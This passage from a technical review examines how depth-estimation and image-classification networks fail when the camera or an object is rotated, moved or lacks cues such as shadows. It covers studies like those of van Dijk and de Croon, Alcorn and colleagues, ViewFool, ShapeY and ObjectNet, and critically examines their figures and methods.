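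When both cues changed, three of the networks, including MonoDepth, tracked the distance well, and the fourth overestimated it. When only the position changed, all four still gave roughly the right distance, though MonoDepth's estimates were slightly too high and more scattered. When only the size changed, none of the networks' distance estimates changed.

The third result shows that these networks did not use familiar size as a cue to distance, even though nearly all the obstacles in KITTI belong to a few classes of predictable size. The result is not an error in itself, because a car that shrinks to a third of its size but touches the road at the same point is geometrically consistent with a miniature car at the original distance.

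### Camera pitch and roll

The cue is reliable if the network can measure the camera's pitch from the image, for example by finding the horizon. Van Dijk and de Croon tested whether it can by comparing the true horizon with the horizon implied by the depth map. To find the implied horizon, they fitted a line to the disparity (the inverse of distance) of the road surface and extended it to zero disparity, which corresponds to infinite distance. A network that assumed a fixed camera would always put the horizon in the same place, and one that measured pitch perfectly would move it as far as the true horizon moved.

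MonoDepth only partly followed the movement of the horizon. Over 1,892 unmodified images, the horizon in its depth estimates moved by 0.60 pixels for every pixel of true movement. The true horizon varied by only about 10 pixels either way in these images, and errors in measuring it could also have lowered the figure. Van Dijk and de Croon therefore cropped the same images at different heights, which shifted the horizon by up to 30 pixels and imitated a pitch of two to three degrees. All four networks again underestimated the shift. In the study's preprint, MonoDepth's figure for this test is 0.71.

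The estimated distances to obstacles also changed. Cropping moves a car and the horizon together without changing the gap $d$ between them, so a network that used this gap would have given the same distance. These networks seem to have used the car's position in the frame instead. If MonoDepth corrected obstacles by the same 71%, a pitch of one degree would leave about 3.6 pixels uncorrected, and the object at 20 metres in the illustrative example would be estimated at 18.8 or 21.3 metres. This error is much smaller than the one in the table, but it would still grow with distance.

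To simulate camera roll, they cropped regions tilted by up to 10 degrees either way from the images and measured the slope of the road in the depth map. All four networks detected the tilt but underestimated it.

### The dark edge under a car

When van Dijk and de Croon pasted a fridge and a dog into a street scene, MonoDepth's depth map showed flat road in place of both. A network that needs only the point where an object touches the road should have been able to place them, even if it had never encountered such objects. MonoDepth did detect a plain black triangle, at a distance that matched the triangle's lowest point. So an object did not need a familiar shape to be detected, but it did need something that the fridge and the dog lacked.

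They looked for this by removing one property at a time. Colour was not the answer. The usual measure of depth error is the average relative error,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|D_i - D_i^*|}{D_i^*}$$

where $D_i$ is the estimated distance at pixel $i$ and $D_i^*$ the true one. It rose only from 0.124 to 0.130 when they converted the images to grey, but to 0.244 when they filled each object with the average colour of its class, which removed the light and dark areas within it. Removing the middle of a car made no significant difference. When they removed its bottom edge, MonoDepth detected only the two sides, as separate thin objects.

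Van Dijk and de Croon then drew car shapes with bottom edges of different brightness and thickness on 60 backgrounds. When the edge was completely black and at least 13 pixels thick, MonoDepth's distance estimate was within 10% of its estimate for a realistic car. A white edge did not work, even though it contrasted with the road about as strongly. Cars in KITTI almost always have a dark shadow underneath. When the researchers painted a similar shadow under the fridge and the dog, MonoDepth detected both, although it detected the fridge only up to the gap between its two doors.

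MonoDepth's cue therefore also depended on a regularity that isn't in the formula. The dark edge exists because the car blocks light from above. Relying on the shadow is a shortcut that fails when an object has none, even if the object stands on flat ground in front of a level camera.

Van Dijk and de Croon could not say whether the cause was a lack of variety in the training images or the convolutional design of the networks. *How Do Vision Transformers See Depth in Single Images?* later repeated the experiments on DPT, a vision transformer. DPT still relied on the contact point, but less than MonoDepth did, and it made some use of size. It followed changes of pitch more closely and detected the fridge when it had no shadow. However, before its training on KITTI, DPT had trained on a larger mixture of images from different cameras, which could explain the improvement just as well as its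 transformer design.

### Training on a narrow range of camera poses

Zhao, Kong and Fowlkes (2020), in *Camera Pose Matters*, tested the effect of variety in camera pose by training the same network on different sets of images from two collections of indoor scenes, the synthetic InteriorNet and the real ScanNet. They drew training sets of 10,000 images from each collection. A "natural" set followed the collection's usual mix of camera poses, and a "restricted" set contained only images from cameras within 5 degrees of level and between 1.45 and 1.55 metres above the floor.

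The network trained on restricted ScanNet images had a relative error of 0.177 on new images of the same kind and 0.317 on natural ones. For InteriorNet, the error rose from 0.150 to 0.265. Networks trained on natural images also did worse when the test images covered all poses evenly. On ScanNet, their error rose from 0.125 to 0.177. These comparisons can't rule out that images from unusual poses are simply harder, but the remedies that Zhao and colleagues tried make that unlikely to be the whole explanation.

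One remedy was to simulate small rotations of the camera and recalculate the depth map for each new view. The other was to give the network the camera's height, pitch and roll as an extra input, encoded as an image. Each pixel of this image holds the distance at which its line of sight would meet the floor or ceiling of an empty room. For the floor, this distance is given by the ground-contact formula, extended to a tilted camera. A network that received only this image, without the photograph, predicted nearly correct depths for the floor.

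With both remedies, the network trained on natural InteriorNet images had an error of 0.095 on natural test images and 0.091 on evenly spread ones, so the unusual poses were no longer harder. On ScanNet they were still harder, with an error of 0.102 on natural images and 0.143 on evenly spread ones. Repeating the rare training images more often made the results worse, with errors above 0.19 on every test set.

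The extra input barely helped networks trained on restricted images, and lowered the error on natural ScanNet images only from 0.317 to 0.301. This is expected because a network cannot learn how depth depends on camera pose if the pose hardly varies in training. For the same reason, adding a tilt sensor to a device is unlikely to help much unless the network has also trained on tilted views.

### Rolled photographs and current depth models

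Current models train on far more varied photographs, but most of these are still level. Tang, Xia and colleagues (2026) call this the horizontal prior in *Breaking the Horizontal Prior*. They present it as previously overlooked, although the two studies above had already described the effects of pitch and roll. They add a test of recent models over a much wider range of roll angles.

Tang and colleagues first estimated the roll of 20,000 photographs from SA-1B, a large public collection. Most were close to level, with a long tail of tilted ones and a small peak near 90 degrees. They attribute the peak to photographs that software had failed to turn upright, and they rotated these by 90 degrees before plotting the final distribution. The shape of this distribution is more reliable than its details, because they measured roll with a network that they had first trained on the assumption that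 most photographs are level, and its average error on their test images was 25.9 degrees. They also checked the most tilted photographs by eye and confirmed that these were tilted.

Tang and colleagues then rotated each image in five standard benchmarks by a random angle within one of four ranges. Before scoring, they adjusted the scale and shift of every depth map to fit the true one, so the errors below exclude mistakes in overall scale. Marigold derives from an image generator, while Depth Anything V2 is a vision transformer that estimates depth directly. The baseline is a network they trained to imitate Depth Anything V2, and the rows under it show the effect of their remedies.

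| Average relative error | Level | 0–15° | 0–45° | 0–90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marigold | 0.130 | 0.146 | 0.171 | 0.200 |
| Depth Anything V2 | 0.096 | 0.109 | 0.119 | 0.127 |
| Baseline | 0.100 | 0.113 | 0.125 | 0.135 |
| Rotation augmentation | 0.104 | 0.111 | 0.114 | 0.119 |
| Horizon levelling | 0.100 | 0.108 | 0.110 | 0.112 |
| Both, with auxiliary tasks | 0.099 | 0.103 | 0.104 | 0.106 |

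Depth Anything V2's average error rises by about a third, from 0.096 to 0.127, but the increase is larger on most of the benchmarks. DIODE, which mixes indoor and outdoor scenes, lowers the average increase because it makes up nearly a quarter of the images and its error, already high on level images (0.245), rises only slightly (to 0.268). On the other four benchmarks, the error rises by 53% to 86%. On ScanNet, for example, it goes from 0.042 to 0.078.

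For small rolls, though, the average overstates the increase in error on every benchmark except KITTI. Between level images and rolls of up to 15 degrees, the error on KITTI rises from 0.077 to 0.115, which accounts for about three-fifths of the average increase. The error on each of the other benchmarks rises by less than 0.01.

### How rotation changes the resolution

KITTI's large increase probably has more to do with the shape of its images than with roads. A rotated rectangle needs a larger frame to hold it, and the network then shrinks that frame until its shorter side is 560 pixels. An image of width $W$ and height $H$, rotated by $\theta$, needs a frame of height

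$$H' = W\sin\theta + H\cos\theta$$

A KITTI image measures 1,242 by 375 pixels. Rotated by 15 degrees, it needs a frame about 684 pixels high, and scaling that frame to the height of the unrotated image shrinks everything in the picture to 55% of its unrotated size. An indoor image of 640 by 480 pixels shrinks only to 76%. Some of the extra error therefore probably comes from lost detail rather than from the change in orientation.

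Tang and colleagues checked for this by cropping the rotated images back to their original number of pixels. The baseline improved slightly, but its error still rose with roll much as before, so resolution does not explain the whole effect. They concede that cropping can't fully correct for resolution on KITTI because it removes too much of the picture. They also found an improvement near 90 degrees, which they attribute partly to sideways photographs in the training data. But the frame also returns to its original dimensions at 90 degrees, so the improvement isn't clear evidence for either explanation.

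*Sphere-Depth* (2026) uses spherical images, which show the camera's whole surroundings. Rotating the camera therefore doesn't push anything out of the picture or require a larger frame, but it does change which parts of the scene are stretched when the image is flattened. The error was still generally lowest near zero pitch and roll and grew towards 40 degrees.

### Three remedies for roll

Tang and colleagues tried rotation augmentation, rotating the training images at random by up to 90 degrees either way. They also cropped the images at random so that the network couldn't learn the angle from the blank corners left by rotation. The augmentation reduced the error for rolls of up to 90 degrees from 0.135 to 0.119, but slightly increased it on level images. They suggest that the rotated images differ too much from those the network's main part originally trained on.

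Horizon levelling does not change the depth network. A second network estimates the roll, and the program rotates the image to undo it before estimating depth. The resulting depth error was 0.112, which is surprisingly low given that the angle estimates are wrong by 25.9 degrees on average. In the test with rolls of up to 45 degrees, the average roll was about 22.5 degrees, and the baseline's error was 0.125. If levelling usually left a tilt of that size, its error should have been similar to the baseline's.

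One likely reason is that the angle errors vary widely around their average. In the examples that Tang and colleagues show, one estimate is within 2 degrees and another is more than 45 degrees off, so levelling may work almost perfectly on many images and fail badly on some. Levelling also crops the image, which restores some of the lost resolution. This would explain why it helps most on KITTI, where it reduced the error from 0.124 to 0.087. We can't tell how much each of these contributes without knowing the spread of the angle errors.

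For rolls of up to 15 degrees, levelling made results slightly worse on every benchmark except KITTI, for example from 0.053 to 0.059 on ScanNet, so its average improvement in that range comes entirely from KITTI. On level images, its results match the baseline's to three decimal places on all five benchmarks, which suggests that Tang and colleagues didn't apply levelling there. If so, the table doesn't show how much levelling would worsen results on ordinary photographs, which are the great majority. A better angle estimate would help, but PerspectiveFields, a recent method, still had an average error of 18.7 degrees on these images. Cameras with motion sensors can avoid the problem by measuring roll directly.

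The third remedy trains the depth network on six additional tasks whose answers don't change when the image rotates. Four come from the DepthCues benchmark and include deciding whether a shadow belongs to an object and which of two objects is larger. In the other two, the network predicts, for each pixel, how far the surface stands out from its immediate surroundings and how steeply its depth changes. After training, the parts of the network that perform these tasks are discarded.

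The lowest error for rolls of up to 90 degrees, 0.106, came from combining the auxiliary tasks with rotation augmentation and levelling. Rotation augmentation and levelling without the auxiliary tasks gave 0.110. Without levelling, the auxiliary tasks reduced the error from 0.119 to 0.114. The auxiliary tasks therefore reduce the error by about 0.004 or 0.005, which is small but, according to Tang and colleagues' own statistical check, unlikely to be chance. None of these tests shows whether the network stopped using vertical position as a cue. Testing that would require moving objects within the image, as van Dijk and de Croon did.

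### Camera movements in the newest models

Moving the camera seems to cause more trouble than moving an object slightly. *Evaluating Robustness of Monocular Depth Estimation with Procedural Scene Perturbations* (2025) applies both kinds of change to computer-generated scenes. Recent models were fairly robust to lighting changes and to small changes in an object's rotation, position or size. They were much less robust to camera roll and to a dolly zoom, which changes the focal length. Because the object movements were small, these results are not evidence about objects lifted well clear of the ground.

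Newer models still do much worse on rolled views, although it's hard to isolate the cause. *SpatialArena* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 52 models on public datasets and on new recordings from a handheld device with one camera facing forwards and two looking up and sideways. The side cameras had a median roll of 50 degrees, whereas the public datasets are almost entirely upright images. The lowest relative error of any model was 14.2% on the new recordings, compared with 2.4% to 8.0% on the individual public datasets. But the new scenes were also larger and often dim, and a single image typically contained both very near and very distant surfaces, so roll accounts for an unknown part of the difference.

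Models that estimate depth from several photographs at once have geometric information that a single image lacks, but roll affects them too. *Which Way Is Up?* (2026) reports that a few rotated photographs in a set made five such models less accurate at estimating the cameras' positions, and that the models' confidence scores did not reliably indicate the loss of accuracy.

Models can receive sideways images even when nobody tilts the camera. Cameras often store an upright portrait photograph sideways, with a tag for rotating it. Photo viewers apply the tag, but most of the official programs that load images into these models do not, so a photograph that looks upright on screen reached four of the five models sideways. ETH3D, one of the benchmarks that Tang and colleagues used, also contains sideways photographs that its original camera files mark as upright. Some of the images in the "level"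 column of their table may therefore have been sideways.

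## Rotating rendered objects through many poses

With a 3D computer model of a bus, it is easy to turn the bus over and leave the rest of the picture unchanged, which nobody can do with a bus in a photograph. The model consists of a mesh of triangles that forms the surface, and images of the paintwork to lay over it. A program called a renderer calculates the picture from the model, a background, a light and a camera position. If two pictures differ only in the bus's pose and a classifier labels them differently, the change in pose must be the cause.

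### Searching for poses that cause errors

Six numbers describe a pose: yaw, pitch, roll and the object's position in three dimensions. Let $w$ stand for these numbers, $R(w)$ for the rendered picture, and $f_t$ for the probability that the classifier gives to a wrong category $t$, such as "snowplow" for a bus. Alcorn and colleagues looked for the pose

$$w^* = \arg\max_w f_t(R(w))$$

Random search tries many random poses and keeps the best one. Gradient search starts from one pose and repeatedly changes it in the direction that raises the probability of $t$. To find that direction, Alcorn and colleagues made a tiny change $h$ to each number and measured its effect on the loss $L = -\log f_t$:

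$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} \approx \frac{L(w_i + h/2) - L(w_i - h/2)}{h}$$

The researchers described each angle by its sine and cosine, which left nine numbers to adjust, so every step of the search required 18 pictures, two for each number. They also tried a differentiable renderer, which calculates the slopes directly.

For each object, the researchers took the 50 wrong labels that random poses had produced most often, then searched for poses that would produce each one. Random search typically succeeded in 78% of attempts and gradient search in 92%. With the differentiable renderer, the success rate was 32%. Its gradients were noisy, but its lighting and image quality also differed, so this rate isn't directly comparable with the other two. The success rates would probably be lower for arbitrary labels, because random poses had already produced every target label.

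Random search can also estimate an error rate, as long as the poses come evenly from a stated range, but gradient search can't.

### Accuracy over the whole range of poses

Alcorn and colleagues bought about 100 3D models and kept the 30 best, 20 of them vehicles. They checked that the renderings looked realistic and that Inception-v3 recognised the objects in ordinary views, with each object upright and turned through a full circle at three distances. Inception-v3 was right 83.23% of the time. They then tested each object in three million random poses. The median accuracy over the 30 objects was 3.09%, with a range from 0.29% for a jeep to 49.88% for an umbrella.

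These two tests differed in the object's distance from the camera as well as its rotation. The ordinary views were at distances of 4, 6 and 8 units, while the random poses varied over a range of 28 units. In the set-up for the differentiable renderer, which Alcorn and colleagues matched closely to the main one, the distances ran from 2 to 30. If the main test used the same distances, nearly four-fifths of its random poses were farther away than any ordinary view. An object that filled the frame at a distance of 4 would take up only 13% of the frame's height at 30. The correct answers came mostly from poses close to the camera.

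The object's position also varied. Only its centre had to be inside the frame, so part of the object could be outside it. The background was white for the ordinary views and grey for the random ones.

The choice of labels probably also lowered the figure. The eight objects with an accuracy below 1% were all vehicles, including a minivan, a minibus, a moving van and a police van. These are separate ImageNet categories, so calling the minivan a minibus counts as an error. But many errors were much stranger. Across all the random poses, Inception-v3 gave the 30 objects 990 of its 1,000 possible labels.

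A small test with balls suggests that distance and position can't explain all the errors. When Alcorn and colleagues repeated the random search with three footballs, Inception-v3 was wrong only 4% or 5% of the time. It was wrong about a volleyball and a table-tennis ball nearly half the time, although many of the wrong labels were reasonable, such as "golf ball". The footballs may have been easier to recognize than objects such as buses because a ball has almost the same outline from every direction. However, a football's black and white pattern may also survive shrinking better than a bus's details, and ImageNet may contain more varied pictures of footballs.

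Alcorn and colleagues tested lighting less extensively, using three brightness settings, and accuracy stayed low in all of them. The typical object's accuracy varied by 2.29 percentage points between settings, which is a small change but large relative to the typical accuracy of 3.09%. The light always pointed straight down, so the results don't show how light from another direction would affect accuracy.

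### Changing one number at a time

Another experiment by Alcorn and colleagues isolates the effect of rotation better. For each object, they took 100 random poses that Inception-v3 had classified correctly, then randomly changed one of the six numbers and held the other five fixed. They did this 100 times for each number and recorded how often the classification became wrong and the smallest change that made it wrong.

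| What changed | Typical share of changes that caused an error | Typical smallest change that caused an error |
|---|---|---|
| Yaw | 69% | 10.31° |
| Pitch | 83% | 8.02° |
| Roll | 81% | 9.17° |
| Distance | 81% | 5.4% of the object's area in the image |
| Horizontal position | 42% | 2.0 pixels |
| Vertical position | 49% | 4.5 pixels |

Distance didn't change during these rotations, so it can't explain the errors. The small angles in the table are the smallest of 100 random changes, and the starting poses were not ordinary views, so the table doesn't show that tipping an upright bus by 8 degrees usually makes the network fail. Changing the yaw caused an error 69% of the time, even though the network was 83% accurate on upright objects turned through every yaw, so many of the starting poses were probably already tilted or barely recognisable.

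### Other networks and other objects

Alcorn and colleagues also showed other networks the poses that Inception-v3 had got wrong with high confidence. AlexNet, an older classifier, was wrong about 99.9% of them, and ResNet-50, a 50-layer relative of ResNet-18, about 99.4%. These rates are weaker evidence of a shared flaw than they seem, because AlexNet was wrong about 99.67% of random poses anyway and gave the same wrong label as Inception-v3 only 10.1% of the time. The result for YOLOv3 is more informative. This network locates objects as well as naming them, and was trained on a different collection of photographs. It was right about 81% of the poses that Inception-v3 had confidently classified correctly, but only 24.5% of those that Inception-v3 had confidently misclassified.

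Alcorn and colleagues then added misclassified poses of the 30 objects to AlexNet's training set. Its error on random poses of these objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%, but on seven new objects from the same categories it fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%. They fairly conclude that the training did not generalise well, though there was some gain. The network may have learned a shortcut instead of getting better at recognising shapes. All the added images had a plain grey background, so it could have used the grey to narrow the choice to the 30 added classes. But guessing among 30 classes would be right only about 3% of the time, and the network was right about 11% of the time.

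Unusual poses also cause errors in real photographs. Alcorn and colleagues collected 150 photographs that Inception-v3 had misclassified and rendered their own objects in matching poses. The network also misclassified 98.3% of the renderings matched to photographs of unusual poses, compared with about 55% of those matched to ordinary-looking photographs.

### The same test with fixed distance

In *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, Abbas and Deny (2022) tested 38 networks on ObjectPose, a dataset of 17 objects shown in the centre of the frame at a fixed distance. They rotated each object through a full turn about each of three axes, in steps of two degrees. Each pose was shown against two photographs of suitable surroundings and a plain grey background, for a total of 27,540 images. The 1,683 images within 10 degrees of upright served as the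 comparison.

All 38 networks did worse on the rotated objects, by 14.5 to 45.5 percentage points and by 29.5 on average. Most had recognised more than 80% of the upright objects, so a typical network still recognised about half or more of the rotated ones. This is a serious weakness, but much less extreme than a median accuracy of 3%.

The choice of objects affects these figures. Abbas and Deny started with about 30 and kept only those that a ResNet-50 recognised at least 90% of the time when upright. This makes it unlikely that poor renderings caused the errors, but it also guarantees ResNet-50 a high score on upright objects, which may exaggerate its drop. It also excludes objects that were hard to recognise when upright, so the average may not apply to them.

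A version of EfficientNet, a convolutional network, had the smallest drop. It was trained on 300 million images with a method called Noisy Student. A smaller version with the same training data did only about as well as many networks trained on far fewer images. SWAG, a family of networks trained on 3.6 billion Instagram images, did not beat the best Noisy Student network. Abbas and Deny point out that Noisy Student randomly rotates and skews its training images, while SWAG's training only cropped and flipped them. Larger training sets seem to help with unusual poses, but these networks also differ in size and training method.

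Even the best network made errors that a person probably wouldn't make, such as calling a cannon a harp and a tank a shield. Other errors were understandable, such as naming the wrong kind of shark when a hammerhead's head was out of sight. Abbas and Deny did not test people, so they couldn't say how many errors were understandable. On photographs of objects filmed from different sides, the average drop was only 5.2 points, possibly because the people filming rarely captured the strangest views.

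All the networks did worst when the object had turned by about 90 degrees, and improved somewhat as the rotation approached 180. This may be because a half-turn often leaves an outline close to the original or its mirror image, while a quarter-turn can show a truck's roof instead of its side. That explanation would fit Cooper and colleagues' finding that networks do better in new orientations if the outline matches a familiar one.

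### Rotating the background with the object

Abbas and Deny also used ObjectPose to test the effects of a tilted object and a tilted camera separately. In one test, they rotated each object in the plane of the image and left the background upright, as if the object had tipped over. In another, they rotated the whole picture, as if the camera had tilted.

Weaker networks did better when the background stayed upright, while the strongest, including the Noisy Student and SWAG networks, did better when it turned with the object. Abbas and Deny think weaker networks use upright features of the background, such as a level road, to help name the object. They think the strongest networks instead do worse with an upright background because it doesn't match the rotated object.

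Two further tests support the explanation for the weaker networks, which became less accurate when grey replaced the background and when the background rotated behind an upright object. The evidence about the strongest networks is less consistent. Their accuracy rose when grey replaced the background, as the mismatch explanation predicts, but did not change when only the background rotated, which also creates a mismatch. A mismatch may matter only if the object is already hard to recognise.

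Other explanations are possible. Noisy Student's training included rotated pictures, although this can't explain why SWAG showed the same pattern. When Abbas and Deny rotated whole pictures, they also cropped them to a circle and filled the corners with grey, which removed about a fifth of each picture. Less background helps the strongest networks and harms the weaker ones, so the crop could have produced some of the difference.

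### Combining rotation with a change of size

Abbas and Deny next rotated the objects about all three axes at once on a grey background, which lowered accuracy by 6 to 16.5 percentage points compared with rotation about a single axis. When they also shrank the objects by random amounts, accuracy was 24.5 to 78.2 points lower than for ordinary views, and the best network was right 75% of the time.

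A simple rule predicted most networks' accuracy under the combined changes:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{rotated and shrunk}) = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{rotated}) \times P(\text{correct} \mid \text{shrunk})$$

For example, a network that correctly identifies 80% of rotated objects and 70% of shrunken ones should correctly identify 56% (0.8 × 0.7) of objects that are both rotated and shrunken. The rule holds exactly if the two kinds of failure are independent. If both changes mostly caused errors on the same images, the combined accuracy would be higher than the product.

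If the rule extends to other changes, as Abbas and Deny suggest it might, a network could handle each change well on its own and still fail when several occur together. Under this rule, six changes that each leave a network 90% accurate would together reduce its accuracy to 53%. This compounding probably explains much of the difference between the ObjectPose results and the 3.09% that Alcorn and colleagues reported, since their random poses combined rotation about three axes with changes in distance and position.

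### Searching for the worst viewpoints

Both studies needed 3D models of their objects, which are expensive and often unrealistic. *ViewFool* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2022) instead used pictures of an object taken from several sides to train a neural radiance field. This small network stores the colour and density at each point in space and can render the object from new viewpoints.

ViewFool looks for a whole region of bad viewpoints instead of a single one. It searches for the probability distribution $p$ over viewpoints $v$ that maximises

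$$\mathbb{E}_{v \sim p}\left[L\big(f(R(v)), y\big)\right] + \lambda H(p)$$

where $L$ is the classifier's loss for the correct label $y$. The entropy $H(p)$ measures how spread out the distribution is, and $\lambda$ sets how much this counts. A single bad viewpoint might be the result of a flaw in the reconstructed object, but this is less likely if the classifier fails across a whole region. Dong and colleagues also assembled ImageNet-V, a test set of about 10,000 images from such viewpoints.

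A deliberate search finds many more errors than a random one. *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023) compared random search with ViewFool, a deliberate search. Against ResNet-50, random search succeeded 64% of the time and ViewFool 92%. Against Swin-B, a vision transformer, the figures were 20% and 74%. So a network that rarely fails on random views can still have viewpoints from which it fails.

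### Training on the worst viewpoints

Ruan and colleagues used this kind of search to improve classifiers. Their method, viewpoint-invariant adversarial training, first finds viewpoints from which the classifier does poorly on each training object. It then trains the classifier with one picture from those viewpoints for every 32 ordinary photographs. The viewpoints become less difficult as the classifier improves, so they have to be updated. Because updating them all would take too long, the program updates them for only one object per category in each pass through the data.

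ViewFool uses a single bell curve to describe the viewpoints that fool a model, so it tends to find only one region of them. Ruan and colleagues used a mixture of 15 bell curves to cover several regions. They also show, with four sofas, that models tend to fail on objects of the same category from similar directions. Their program therefore reused viewpoints it had found for another object in the category half the time.

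They used computer models of 1,000 objects, ten from each of 100 categories, with nine in each category for training and one for testing. The table shows the results for ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. The "worst views" come from a new search against each trained classifier.

| Training images added to the photographs | ResNet-50, ordinary photographs | ResNet-50, worst views | ViT-B/16, ordinary photographs | ViT-B/16, worst views |
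|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 9.0% | 92.9% | 29.1% |
| Renderings from common viewpoints | 85.8% | 19.3% | 92.8% | 46.5% |
| Renderings from random viewpoints | 85.8% | 33.5% | 92.8% | 67.3% |
| Renderings from the worst viewpoints | 85.7% | 59.6% | 92.6% | 83.1% |

Training ResNet-50 on renderings from common viewpoints raised its accuracy on the worst views by about 10 points, so part of the gain comes simply from training on rendered objects. Training on random viewpoints raised it by a further 14 points, and training on the worst viewpoints by another 26. Accuracy on ordinary photographs hardly changed.

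These gains carried over to new objects much better than those of Alcorn and colleagues. Ruan and colleagues trained on nine objects per category, while Alcorn and colleagues used one and suspected that more would help. The training methods and networks also differed, so we can't be sure that the number of objects was the reason.

The gains on other datasets were smaller. On ImageNet-V, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 28.2% to 39.0%, compared with 32.8% after training on random viewpoints. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects in unusual positions, it rose only from 35.9% to 37.4%. Accuracy rose nearly as much on ImageNet-A, whose photographs were selected because classifiers get them wrong, not for their viewpoints. The gain on ObjectNet may therefore have little to do with viewpoint.

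Ruan and colleagues also used their search to build ImageNet-V+, with about 100,000 images, and tested 40 existing models on it. The best of these was right 29.4% of the time, while their own ViT-B/16 scored 75.5%. But ImageNet-V+ seems to show the same 1,000 objects they used for training and testing, so most of those objects would have been in their model's training data.

The training pictures also showed each object only from the upper hemisphere, which leaves out views such as the underside of a bus. Even within that range, a search that finds no error doesn't prove that none exists. An extended version of the study, *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023), adds a method for certifying a radius around a viewpoint within which the classifier's answer should stay the same.

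### Views that hide an object's shape

Some of the worst viewpoints are difficult for any viewer. A framed painting seen exactly from the side is only a thin strip. This is an accidental viewpoint, meaning that the camera's alignment with the object hides its three-dimensional structure. Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Not all Views are Created Equal*, tried to separate accidental viewpoints from those that are merely rare in training data.

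They studied nine networks, including CLIP and DINOv2, that turn an image into a list of numbers, or features, for other programs to use. For each view $v$, they measured how much the features $f$ changed between that view and its close neighbours $N(v)$:

$$\mathrm{ins}(v) = \frac{1}{|N(v)|}\sum_{u \in N(v)} d\big(f(v), f(u)\big)$$

where $d$ is the cosine distance, which is small when two lists of numbers point in similar directions. They called the 3% of views with the highest scores unstable. They then sorted these into two groups by the similarity of their features and, after looking at examples, labelled the more compact group accidental and the other out-of-distribution.

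One of their two datasets has 72 views of each of 8,200 computer models of household products. On this dataset, the correct category was among CLIP's five best guesses for 68.7% of stable views, 42.6% of out-of-distribution views and only 3.0% of accidental ones. Some of this difference may come from the objects, since flat things such as paintings have accidental views and side tables may have none. The two groups are also not cleanly separated. A person who labelled 2,000 views as accidental or not agreed with the grouping based on CLIP's features 68.8% of the time, the lowest agreement for any of the nine networks.

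Michalkiewicz and colleagues also measured whether different networks placed the same views in each group. For each pair of networks, they divided the number of views that both placed in a group by the number that at least one placed there. This ratio averaged 0.99 for stable views, 0.52 for accidental ones and 0.12 for out-of-distribution ones. The 0.99 means little because each network counted about 97% of views as stable, so even random choices would give about 0.94. But random choices would give at most 0.015 for the two smaller groups, well below even 0.12. The networks agreed fairly well about which views hide an object's shape, but much less about which other views were unstable. Biases specific to each network, perhaps from its training data, probably cause much of the instability in out-of-distribution views.

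Simple classifiers trained on the features of a single image distinguished stable from unstable views of the household products with 82% to 97% accuracy, depending on the network. A program could therefore flag an unstable view as doubtful without moving the camera, although the network's answer for such a view is not always wrong.

### Matching shapes without naming them

A classifier can name an object correctly from its colour or background, and it can be marked wrong for confusing a minivan with a minibus. *ShapeY* (Nam, Rios and Mel, 2026) avoids both problems by removing colour, texture and category names from the test. Its 68,200 images show 200 objects from 20 categories, all plain grey on a black background. Each object appears in 341 views, which combine changes in yaw, pitch, roll and position.

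The test uses the network's features to find the image most similar to a given one. The match is correct if it shows the same object. A nearly identical view would make this easy, so Nam and colleagues exclude views of the object too close to the original. In their main comparison, a correct match has to differ from the original by at least 27 degrees in both pitch and roll. Images of other objects remain in every pose, including the original one, so a network that compares poses instead of shapes will choose the wrong object.

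Nam and colleagues tested 321 networks. DINOv2 did best, with 62% correct matches, while a ResNet-50 got 53%. The networks had the most trouble with rotation in depth and much less with rotation in the plane of the image. Larger networks did better than smaller ones in some families and worse in others. Every network except DINOv2 was trained only on ImageNet, so the test gives little evidence about today's largest models.

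To check whether the results could be due to plain grey objects looking so unlike photographs, Nam and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses a network's frozen features, to name the objects. Using ResNet-50's features, the probe named the category correctly about 86% of the time and the individual object about 79% of the time. They conclude that unfamiliar images are not a serious problem. The probe shows that the features contain enough information to tell the objects apart. But it was trained on ShapeY images, so it could learn which features to use, while the matching test treats every feature the same. A low matching score may therefore mean that shape information is mixed with pose information rather than missing.

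Changing the background made matching much harder. In one test, images of the same object had a light background while all the other objects kept their black one. ResNet-50 chose a different object nearly 60% of the time, even when an identical view of the right object was available on the light background. The test design partly explains this result, because two images with black backgrounds are similar in that respect, but the object's shape clearly did not outweigh the background.

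Further training helped only partly. Nam and colleagues trained ResNet-50 to tell half of ShapeY's objects apart, and its rate of correct matches on the other half rose from 53% to 70%. When they withheld whole categories, the rate was 65%. But the retrained networks failed almost completely when the background changed, even when the viewpoint stayed the same. Training had made the features less sensitive to rotation but more dependent on the black background that every training image shared.

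Most of the errors were between objects of similar shape, but some matches paired objects that Nam and colleagues describe as "obviously completely different". ResNet-50 judged one view of a train to be more similar to a pistol than to another view of the same train. DINOv2 made errors of this kind too. Nam and colleagues call them infrequent but give examples rather than a rate, and a few could involve views in which most of both objects' shape is hidden. The number of mismatches also depends on the size of the collection, because each new object adds possible wrong matches for the existing images and no right ones. DINOv2's score of 62% on these objects could therefore only stay the same or fall if the collection grew.

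## Controlled photographs and road incidents

With rendered objects, researchers can change only the pose, but a classifier might fail because the objects look artificial, and a search over poses can find views that rarely occur in life. Photographs of real objects are a check on both problems. Existing collections are of little use because photographers prefer ordinary views, so researchers have to photograph objects in unusual positions on purpose.

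### Collecting ObjectNet

Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid people to photograph household objects in their own homes for *ObjectNet*. For each photograph, a phone app randomly picked one of 50 rotations of the object, one of three camera viewpoints (from above, from the side or at 45 degrees) and one of four rooms. A chair was therefore about as likely to be upside down in a bathroom as upright in a living room.

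Contributors chose an object from a list of names, without seeing example pictures that might have influenced which chair or teapot they picked. The app then showed a plain box with labelled faces, such as the front and top of a chair, and turned it from the usual position to the required one. It also drew the box over the camera's view so contributors could line up the object. Contributors could match the requested rotation to within about 20 degrees.

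Barbu and colleagues collected 95,824 images from nearly 6,000 people and kept 50,000, which show 313 kinds of object. Many of the rejected images were photographs of a screen, taken by people who did not own the object. The checkers were told to remove only clear violations, because removing every image they found hard to recognise would have biased the test in favour of people.

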